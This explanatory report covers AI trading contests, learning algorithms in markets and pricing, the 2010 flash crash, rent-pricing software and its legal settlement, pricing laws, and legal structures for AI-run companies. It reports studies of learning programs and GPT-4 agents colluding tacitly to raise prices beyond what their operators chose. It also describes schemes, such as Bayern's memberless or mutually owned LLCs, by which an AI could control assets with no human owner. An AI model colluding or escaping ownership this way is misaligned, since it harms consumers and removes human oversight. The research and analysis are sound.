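Together, the models lost about 30% of the $60,000. The ranking is weak evidence of their skill, because their balances moved so much. DeepSeek was up 46% at one point, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, but kept only a tenth of that gain.

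A rough calculation shows how much luck could matter. If a trader with no skill breaks even on average but its balance typically moves by 8% a day, the typical movement over 17 days is 8% × √17, or about 33%. Such a trader would match or beat Qwen's 22% gain about a quarter of the time. Among six of them trading independently, at least one would do so about four times in five. Even a skilled model that gained 0.5% a day on average, with the same daily swings, would need about 1,000 days of trading before its record was clearly better than chance.

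Nof1 soon started another round, with $320,000 to trade in US shares instead of crypto. It ran several competitions at once, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. If a model does well in all of them, luck is a less likely explanation. Developers have released much stronger models since 2025, so the losses in the first contest are poor evidence of what AI traders can do now.

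Bots can profit on prediction markets, where people bet on events, without forecasting anything. If a "yes" contract costs 47 cents and the matching "no" costs 51 cents, a bot can buy both for 98 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo et al., 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million in a year from price gaps on the prediction market Polymarket. A fixed rule can find the simplest of these gaps, so bots' profits are weak evidence that language models trade well.

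### Simulated traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs may learn to limit competition with each other even if nobody tells them to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this in a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. For example, if two funds learn that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1, both may be tempted to limit their buying to keep the price down.

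| What the funds do | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 400 each | $8.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 300 each | $6.00 | $1,800 each |
| One holds back, the other does not | 300 and 450 | $7.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Both funds earn more if they both hold back, but each could earn still more if only the other held back. Other investors lose when the funds hold back, because the price reflects less of what the funds know.

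Dou and colleagues gave the funds' role to programs that learn by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. Each program knew the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and chose one of 15 order sizes. It kept a score, *Q*, for each order size in each situation, and updated the score after every trade:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + ρ × best *Q* in the next situation).

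With α at 0.01, each result moved the score only 1% of the way towards the new evidence. The weight on the future, ρ, was 0.95. The programs tried orders at random at first and gradually settled on those with the best scores. They did not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate. Their average profits still ended up between the competitive level and what a perfect cartel would earn.

The programs came to collude in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading and many investors ignored short-term news, so the programs could tell from prices whether a rival had traded aggressively. They learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one. This punished any program that did not hold back, much as members of a human cartel punish a cheat.

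When prices were noisier, all the programs mistakenly learned to trade too cautiously, and all of them profited. If a program placed a large order just as random traders bought the same asset, it paid a high price and lost heavily. The order's score fell, so the program stopped using it and the score was never corrected. Lucky orders did not cause the opposite error, because the program kept repeating them until their scores came down.

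In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. His objection is somewhat persuasive in the noisy case, since no program there punishes another. But in both cases, other investors face less informative prices and a less liquid market. Antitrust law mostly depends on finding communication or shared intent.

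How often this would happen in real markets is uncertain. The main simulations had only two informed traders, and profits above the competitive level shrank as the number grew. The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years at one trade a second, around the clock. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets, which is much faster. But two funds that train separately may not learn to cooperate, because each has practised against its own simulated rivals.

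Simulations with other designs have produced similar results. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level. Aldridge reports an experiment in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other. People have also kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide in a real market with many more than two traders. In 1994, Christie and Schultz found that dealers on the US exchange Nasdaq avoided quoting many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more.

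### The crash of 6 May 2010

Programs that don't learn can also harm a market by reacting to each other. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. People decided to make the sale, but the algorithm that executed it was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The program took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount partly by hand.

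The volume rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. If 30,000 contracts traded in a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute was 2,700, and the target doubled if volume did. But high-frequency traders were passing many of the same contracts among themselves. At one point they traded 27,000 contracts within seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official findings covered in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

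Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. They bought at first, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further. Longer-term sellers offered about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers wanted, several times what high-frequency traders and other market makers were ever willing to hold. The high-frequency traders therefore did not start the crash, but they could not absorb the excess selling and probably made the crash worse.

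At 2:45:28, the exchange's software detected that further trades could push the price down too far and stopped trading for five seconds. New buying orders arrived during the pause, which was too short for a person to work out what was happening, and the price began to recover. The selling program carried on until 2:51, when the market was already rising.

The disruption had already spread to individual shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that many firms' programs had reached their own safety limits and stopped trading. So few real offers were left that some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had meant to trade at. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price, many of them for ordinary households.

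That evening, officials at the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel those trades. They chose the 60% threshold after the event, and someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. Exchanges later introduced price bands for individual shares, which trigger a pause in trading before prices can move that far.

### Who controls the trade

The five control questions have different answers for each kind of program.

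| | Execution algorithm | High-frequency market maker | Model that picks positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The manager who wants to buy or sell | The trading firm | The fund's staff, or the contest's organiser |
| Selects each transaction | The manager chooses the asset and the total; the program chooses how to split it | The program, in markets and within limits that staff set | The model, within any risk limits |
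| Approves it | The manager, once for the whole order | Nobody | Usually nobody |
| Can stop or reverse it | The manager can cancel what remains; the exchange can pause trading and cancel extreme trades | The firm can switch the program off; the exchange has the same powers | Staff can halt the model and sell its holdings at the market price; the exchange has the same powers |
| Receives the proceeds | The manager's clients | The firm's owners | Whoever supplied the capital, less any fees |

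European rules require trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their unfilled orders at once. It cannot undo completed trades, so a firm that switches off its program still has to find a buyer for its holdings. The function protects a firm from a faulty program, but if many firms use it at the same time, as their safety limits made them do in 2010, the remaining sellers have almost nobody to trade with.

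## Prices set by algorithms

Algorithmic pricing means that software sets or recommends a price using data on demand, costs or competitors. No reliable figure exists for the share of all prices that software sets, though researchers have measured the share in a few markets. In US rental housing, one of the best documented of these markets, a person can still reject the price that the software recommends.

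### Three kinds of pricing software

The simplest programs follow a competitor's price. A seller of running shoes might tell its program to charge €1 less than the cheapest rival but never less than €70. The seller has then made the decision in advance.

Two such rules can produce absurd prices when each is based on the other's price. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, which would take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

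Other programs estimate how many units will sell at each price and pick the most profitable price. Suppose the shoes cost the shop €60 a pair, and past sales suggest it will sell 240 − 2*p* pairs a week at a price of *p* euros. Its expected weekly profit is (*p* − 60)(240 − 2*p*) euros.

| Price | Expected sales | Profit per pair | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | 80 | €20 | €1,600 |
| €90 | 60 | €30 | €1,800 |
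| €100 | 40 | €40 | €1,600 |

The program charges €90. If a rival's sale reduces expected demand to 220 − 2*p*, the best price drops to €85. A general rule gives the same answers:

best price = cost / (1 − 1/*e*),

where *e* is the elasticity of customers' demand. At €90 it is 3, so a 1% price rise would cut sales by about 3%, and 60 / (1 − 1/3) is 90. Customers with few alternatives have a lower elasticity, so the program charges them more.

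A learning system can find a good price by experiment. It might charge €85, €90 and €95 on different days, record the profits and then mostly charge the most profitable one, while still trying another price one day in twenty in case demand has changed. The shop sets the goal and the permitted range, and the software chooses the price. Commercial products often combine these methods.

### How common it is

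Outsiders usually have to infer from a shop's prices whether it uses pricing software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Chen, Mislove and Wilson collected four months of prices for 1,641 best-selling products. They looked for sellers who changed a price at least 20 times and closely tracked a target, such as the lowest rival price or Amazon's own. More than 500 sellers met both criteria. The test misses programs that respond only to a seller's own stock or sales, and it could wrongly flag a person who updates prices often by hand.

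In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large US online retailers. Two retailers could change prices every hour, one did so daily and two weekly. The weekly retailers charged about 30% more for the same products than the fastest one. Brown and MacKay argue that a difference in speed can itself lead to higher prices without any agreement among retailers, because a slow retailer gains little from a price cut if it knows that a faster rival will respond within hours.

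Surveys give a broader but less precise picture. In the European Commission's 2017 inquiry into e-commerce, 53% of retailers tracked competitors' online prices. Of those, 67% used software to do it, and 78% of the software users then adjusted their own prices. This implies that about 28% of retailers adjusted their prices after tracking competitors' prices with software, though some made the changes by hand. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites newer evidence from hiring, which shows that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. This growth suggests that firms are investing in AI pricing, but it doesn't measure how many prices AI sets.

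Figures for rental housing are better because the main supplier, RealPage, disclosed how many homes use its products. As of 2023, its software recommended rents for about 4.2 million homes, or 10.4% of rentals in US metropolitan areas. Calder-Wang and Kim calculate in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026) that the software covers about 21% of homes in buildings with at least five units and over 30% in buildings with at least 20. White House economists put the multifamily share at nearly one in four.

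Calder-Wang and Kim also compiled their own list of adopters from archived conference surveys, software companies' press releases and social media. By 2019, all of the 20 largest management companies had adopted pricing software, and it was in use for 34% of the apartments in the study's data, which mostly cover large, professionally managed buildings.

Airlines have used such programs for decades. In 1972 Kenneth Littlewood, an analyst at the British airline BOAC, published a rule for deciding when to stop selling discount seats. If a discount ticket costs $150 and a full fare $400, the airline should hold back a seat when the chance of selling it at full fare is above 150/400, or 37.5%. Nearly every large airline now uses revenue management, which forecasts those chances for many fares and flights at once, and nearly every large hotel chain does much the same with rooms. There is no reliable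 figure for how many fares or room rates take effect without a person's review.

In July 2025, Delta Air Lines' president said that a newer pricing system from the Israeli company Fetcherr covered about 3% of the airline's domestic business and that the goal was about 20% by the end of the year, according to One Mile at a Time's *Delta Using AI For Pricing Tickets, To Manipulate Market, Increase Profits*. *Delta’s AI Ambition Puts Dynamic Pricing Back Under Scrutiny* (Fisher, 2026) still cited the 20% target in August 2026 but gave no figure for what Delta had achieved.

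### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how stations' profit margins changed. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

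Better-run stations might both adopt software and earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it was. Assad and colleagues therefore used brand-wide adoption to predict whether each station would adopt. Margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted. The 2020 working paper put the increase at about 9% on average and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would be a little over 2 cents.

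Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations with no competitors. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits software that gradually learned not to undercut its rival. But the adoption dates are estimates, and Assad and colleagues could not inspect the programs. German law also requires stations to report price changes immediately for publication, so rivals can respond within minutes more easily than in most other markets.

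### What the software did to US rents

Rent-pricing software could raise rents by responding faster to demand or by helping landlords coordinate. In a recession, faster responses should lower rents and fill more apartments, while coordination should keep rents high. Calder-Wang and Kim found that, compared with similar buildings, those using the software lowered rents and filled more apartments during the 2008–2010 recession, then charged more and had more vacancies during the 2014–2016 recovery. This is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive to demand.

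Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. Adopters charged higher rents and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. Rising costs could produce the same pattern, so they estimated how tenants choose between buildings and calculated the costs implied by each theory of landlords' behaviour. Under the correct theory, unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to factors that affect only the landlord's markup. The test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same program, but they found no significant evidence of coordination between users of rival programs.

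Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra markup at $25 per apartment per month in 2019. For 4.2 million apartments, this comes to about $1.3 billion a year, although they report $1.5 billion.

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a much higher estimate of the cost of coordination, at $70 a month for each apartment in a building that used the software and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) uses two elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for the whole market. The assumed elasticity moves closer to the market's as more apartments use the software.

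A simplified calculation shows how this produces a figure near $70. If a quarter of a city's apartments use the software, the elasticity is 4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.08. Under the pricing rule above, a rent of $1,500 implies a cost of about $1,132. At the same cost, a landlord who priced alone would face an elasticity of 4.79 and charge about $1,431, or $69 less.

The $25 estimate deserves more weight because Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether users of the software coordinated, whereas the Council's method assumes that they do. The Council also acknowledged that its elasticities did not change with the level of rents, although in economic theory they should.

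Even joint pricing might not bring landlords much. A nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, according to research by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol described in a PYMNTS article. Landlords in a tight market therefore have less competition to suppress, which could explain why the $25 is small. Pooled data might also raise rents even if each landlord still competes, because every landlord would know more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate that effect from collusion.

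### Simulated sellers

The best-known simulation of pricing software is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Two programs sold similar products and learned by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Dou and colleagues later used for trading programs. Fish and colleagues reused the same market, in which firm *i*'s sales are

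*qᵢ* = 100 × exp((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1].

Each customer buys from one of the two firms or buys nothing (the 1 in the denominator). When a firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to the other firm and others stop buying. Each unit costs 1 to make. The formula gives the following profits.

| What the firms do | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
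| Compete | 1.47 each | 22.3 each |
| Price as one monopolist | 1.93 each | 33.7 each |
| One undercuts the other | 1.66 and 1.93 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

As with the two trading funds, each firm could gain by undercutting the other. Calvano and colleagues' programs nevertheless earned 70–90% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, which would make undercutting unprofitable.

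Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices but found that punishment did not explain them. They switched off learning and tested how the programs responded to different price cuts. The apparent punishment deterred only cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped trying profitable cuts. Customers are no better off, but the finding weakens the comparison with a human cartel.

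A more practical objection is that the programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) says Q-learning is too slow for a live market, but that a firm could program the same punishing rule directly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced algorithm learned to collude much faster in some runs.

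The simulations may also make it unrealistically easy to monitor a rival. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), collusion was more likely when programs could detect and respond to a competitor's current price change. The paper concludes that concern about algorithmic collusion may be exaggerated for many markets where programs can't easily do this.

Language models do not need the long training period. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents the market's price history and asked them to maximise long-run profit, without telling them the demand formula or suggesting that they cooperate. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. Instructions that repeated the profit goal led to higher prices than instructions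 that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a competitor, and profits came close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked at the notes the agents wrote for themselves. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

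The results held with the newer GPT-5.2 and when demand was noisy or the two firms used different algorithms. But the main experiment had only two sellers with one product each, and a real shop may face dozens of rivals, and high prices may attract more. Companies have begun to let language models set prices, including in experimental shops run by an AI agent. A manager who tells an agent to protect profits could therefore get higher prices than she would have chosen, even if neither contacts a competitor.

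### Who decides the rent

RealPage's software recommends rents to property managers, who can accept or review them. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of recommendations, a figure Calder-Wang and Kim take from the news organisation ProPublica. This rate does not show how often managers would have chosen the same rent themselves, a limitation that also applies when staff approve an AI agent's proposals. Managers may also have little reason to investigate a recommendation if head office judges them by whether they follow the software. García, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022) studied mid-sized European hotels where managers were often slow to act on software's non-binding price recommendations.

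The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the company used landlords' private data to align rents that should have been set in competition. The parties announced a settlement in November 2025, under which RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A judge approved it in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data to calculate rents and stop training its models on active leases. It must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance (ProPublica).

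Because the case settled, no court decided whether the software had broken antitrust law. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, tells landlords that they can carry on mostly as before. That may understate the change, since the data rules remove one way the software could coordinate rents. But managers can still accept nearly every recommendation, because the settlement limits the data the software can use and does not require a person to make the decision.

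Separate settlements bind some landlords. In March 2026, a judge approved one with Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, with about 950,000 homes (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). North Carolina is still pursuing its own case against RealPage, according to WSOC-TV.

### Pricing laws in late 2026

New US laws mostly address two practices: competing landlords sharing rent software, and companies using a customer's personal data to set that customer's price, known as surveillance pricing. New York State has acted on both. New York and Connecticut restricted rent algorithms in 2025, and cities including San Francisco, Philadelphia, Minneapolis, Seattle and Portland have passed similar measures, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

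New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since 10 November 2025, requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Each violation can cost a business up to $1,000, and the state does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*. A federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge to the law in October 2025.

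Other places have gone beyond requiring disclosure and banned surveillance pricing. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) lists bans in New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. New York City's council approved a ban on 12 November 2026, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. A similar state bill had passed in June, but the governor had not yet signed it. New Jersey also froze new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (PYMNTS, 2026).

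A California law in force since January 2026 restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms in agreements between competitors and bars companies from coercing others to follow a recommended price. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) supported a further bill in June, but Smalley's November list of states with bans did not include California. European Union law has required sellers since 2022 to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price.

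Lawmakers have acted on limited evidence. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that the pricing consultancies it examined had at least 250 clients (Fortune, 2026). The commission now says it learned nothing from that study about actual pricing decisions. In October 2026, it ordered nine companies, including Delta, Walmart, Target, Uber and Instacart, to explain whether they use personal data to set prices or pay (Wenk, 2026, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*). Delta, Walmart and Target deny personalising prices in this way. All nine companies have 45 days to respond, and their answers could provide the first reliable figures.

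These laws would reveal little about who controls prices. In New York, a shop that uses personal data to set prices must display the notice even if an employee approves each price. If software chooses every price using only the shop's own sales data, and no personal data, the shop does not have to disclose that.

### Who controls the price

The table below lists answers to the five control questions for a marketplace seller, a landlord and an airline. The airline column relies on what Delta told three senators in a letter about its Fetcherr trial.

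| | Seller with a price-following rule | Landlord using rent software | Airline using AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The seller | The building's owner or manager, though the software company decides how the program pursues it | The airline |
| Selects each price | The seller's rule, from rivals' prices | The software proposes; the manager usually accepts | The software proposes; analysts can adjust |
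| Approves it | Nobody, within the seller's limits | The property manager | Analysts oversee the recommendations, though perhaps not each fare |
| Can stop or reverse it | The seller can switch off the program; completed sales usually stand | The manager can reject a rent; a signed lease normally stands | The airline can withdraw a fare; tickets already sold usually stand |
| Receives the proceeds | The seller, less marketplace fees | The building's owner, less fees | The airline, less the supplier's fee |

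In that letter, Delta (2025) called the tool "decision-support" and said that analysts "oversee and fine-tune" its recommendations. It also said it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. If only 20 million of them changed once a day, a thousand analysts working eight hours would have less than a second and a half for each change. Analysts can correct patterns they notice, but if the system covers a large share of the network, the software must select most individual changes.

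## Companies that AI agents manage in law

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Someone else has to make its decisions, and whoever does so also controls its property. If an AI agent makes a company's decisions, it controls assets, such as bank accounts, that it cannot hold in its own name.

### An ordinary company with an AI agent in charge

The simplest way to have an AI agent manage a company requires no new law. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of US company whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts. The person then gives an AI agent access to the company's email, shop software and bank account, and tells it to run the business. An agent called Luna does something similar at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Luna chooses the stock,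 sets the prices and hires the staff, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

An agent in this position runs a company without holding a legal office in it. Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be human beings, as Arbel and colleagues note. LLCs are more flexible, since another company can manage one, but a program is neither a human being nor a legal entity. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers a future in which the law makes advanced AI systems legal persons, so that they could serve as directors, officers or managers. For now, an owner who lets an agent run her LLC keeps the profits and can revoke the agent's access at any time.

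### Bayern's company without members

In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing US law might let the owner leave altogether. Suppose she owns a few vending machines. His method would work roughly as follows:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
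3. She transfers the machines, the money and the rights to the software to the company.
4. She resigns as a member, and the operating agreement provides that the company will continue without her.

The company would still own the machines, and the AI system would still direct the company. Nobody would be entitled to the profits, so the system could keep spending them on the business. This arrangement comes closer than any other to making an AI system a full economic principal, although the company would own the money.

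Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has gone without members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement may be able to override this rule. He also suggested using two LLCs. The owner makes each company a member of the other and then resigns from both, so neither is ever without a member.

Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer think courts would reject this reading. Legislators allowed a short gap in membership so that, for example, a dead owner's heirs could take over, and it would be odd to treat that gap as permission for a permanently ownerless company. An operating agreement is also a contract, and it is unclear who could enforce or amend it once the last member is gone. Bayern's argument is ingenious, but I don't expect a bank or supplier to rely on it before a court approves it.

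Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted that such companies were possible and warned in 2018 that states would find it hard to stop them. States earn fees from the companies that register with them, so each has a reason to allow what other states forbid.

### Blockchain companies

Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, register as LLCs. A DAO is a group that holds money on a blockchain and acts through smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on the blockchain. Under Wyoming's law, the founders can choose whether members or an algorithm will manage the DAO. If an algorithm manages it, the DAO must use smart contracts that people can update. A DAO that does nothing for a year dissolves. Vermont, Tennessee and Utah have passed their own laws for blockchain organisations.

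"Algorithmic" management may involve no AI. A typical smart contract counts the members' votes and releases money if a proposal passes, so people still decide. But a smart contract could also carry out whatever a language model recommended. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes plans by the school's legal clinic for an "AI DAO LLC", whose first business would be generating inventions.

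### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware, where more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may let an AI agent serve as a company's legal manager. In 2025, legislators asked the state's AI Commission to draft a law by January 2026, according to the State of Delaware. The resulting draft for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. It would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which could operate only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules.

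An AIC would have one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. Unlike any program today, the AI agent would be the company's agent in the legal sense. For fraud and other claims that depend on a state of mind, the draft presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training, and that it intends its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences.

The member could replace or retrain the agent, or dissolve the company at any time. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days. Profits could go only to the member, although the agent could decide when to pay them out. The plan's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that AI agents could file lawsuits, but under the draft only the member could start one in the company's name.

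Several conditions are meant to protect the people and companies that deal with an AIC:

- **Capital.** The company's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set the amount. If it were $100,000, a company with debts of $400,000 would need assets of more than $500,000.
- **Records.** The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record. The member must keep the records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial.
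- **Disclosure.** Before dealing with anyone, the company must name its member and explain that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it and where to complain.
- **Suspension.** The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the company to dissolve. The member could appeal to a committee that the Secretary of State chairs, but generally not to a court.

Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole sandbox would close after 30. An AIC could not be a bank.

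The draft's definitions of "entity" and "counterparty" make the trial narrower than most accounts of it suggest. An entity cannot be an individual, and only an entity could apply to join the sandbox and become an AIC's member. An AIC could test its service only with a counterparty, which must also be an entity. Read literally, these rules would stop an AIC from running a shop like Andon Market, whose customers are mostly individuals. They also mean that the member named on the public certificate would always be another organisation, so a reader might have to look through several companies to find the human owner.

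The draft bars one AIC from owning another, and an AIC with no member would dissolve. These rules block the simplest versions of Bayern's method, but they do not expressly prevent an AIC from owning the LLC that serves as its member. The two companies would then own each other, with no human owner. The committee could refuse such an applicant, but requiring every AIC to have a human beneficial owner would be safer.

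### The argument over Delaware's plan

No AIC exists as of early December 2026. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, and *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* (Clark, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. State Representative Cyndie Romer expects the General Assembly to consider the bill in 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax.

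John Nay, the founder of the compliance software company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, make the case for the bill in a Fortune article, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). They argue that software will do business on its own whatever the law provides, that a legal identity would give injured parties someone to sue, and that without a supervised home in the United States, the activity would move offshore. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents are already making transactions with no clearly accountable party.

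An injured supplier can already sue an ordinary LLC whose owner lets an agent run it, so the AIC's main benefits would be capital, records and disclosure. In return, the member would get a stronger liability shield. Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts if the company was merely their instrument. The draft would rule out liability on that ground alone as long as the AIC had enough capital. The member would still be liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the company do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

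Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, who also teaches law, questions whether it would work at all.

The draft itself gives some reason to doubt that the shield would work, though this may not be Lipton's reason. The member must add money whenever the company is not adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. If the agent of the company with $500,000 in assets breaks a contract and adds $2 million to the company's debts, its debts and minimum capital will total $2.5 million. A creditor could then argue that the member owes the company another $2 million. A court might reject this argument, because the draft also makes the company's debts its own. A clear limit on the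 member's contributions would settle the matter, but it would leave some victims unpaid.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to request documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he complained of a "lack of transparency". The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

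The complaint about transparency is partly justified. Anyone could read an AIC's certificate, but the records that its owner gave the state would be exempt from public disclosure. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but could choose whether to publish anything sooner. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a company's records may include trade secrets, but publishing each company's assets, number of transactions and serious errors would reveal few of them.

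The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points to a conflict of interest, since the plan's public advocates are the official who would run the trial and the founder of the company helping to build it. Delaware also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new type of company as a benefit to the state's finances. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 10,000 of them would add only about half a percent to the $2 billion. The money would matter more if the trial led to a permanent law and companies chose Delaware because of it.

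### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a broader version of the same idea, a human-owned, AI-run company they call the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp. They designed it partly for cases in which many agents work together and nobody can tell afterwards which agent did what, or for whom.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, without which its acts would have no legal effect. The human owners would first give the certificate to a managing AI system, which could pass limited permissions to others. For example, the managing system might let a purchasing agent spend up to $500 on printer paper. When that agent places an order, the supplier checks the certificate to learn which A-corp is buying. In a dispute, a registry identifies the A-corp's human owners. The supplier does not need to know which copy of which model sent the order, or whether that copy still exists.

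The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Other claims would be against the A-corp's own assets. A certified order, like a signed payment, may not be what the owner wanted.
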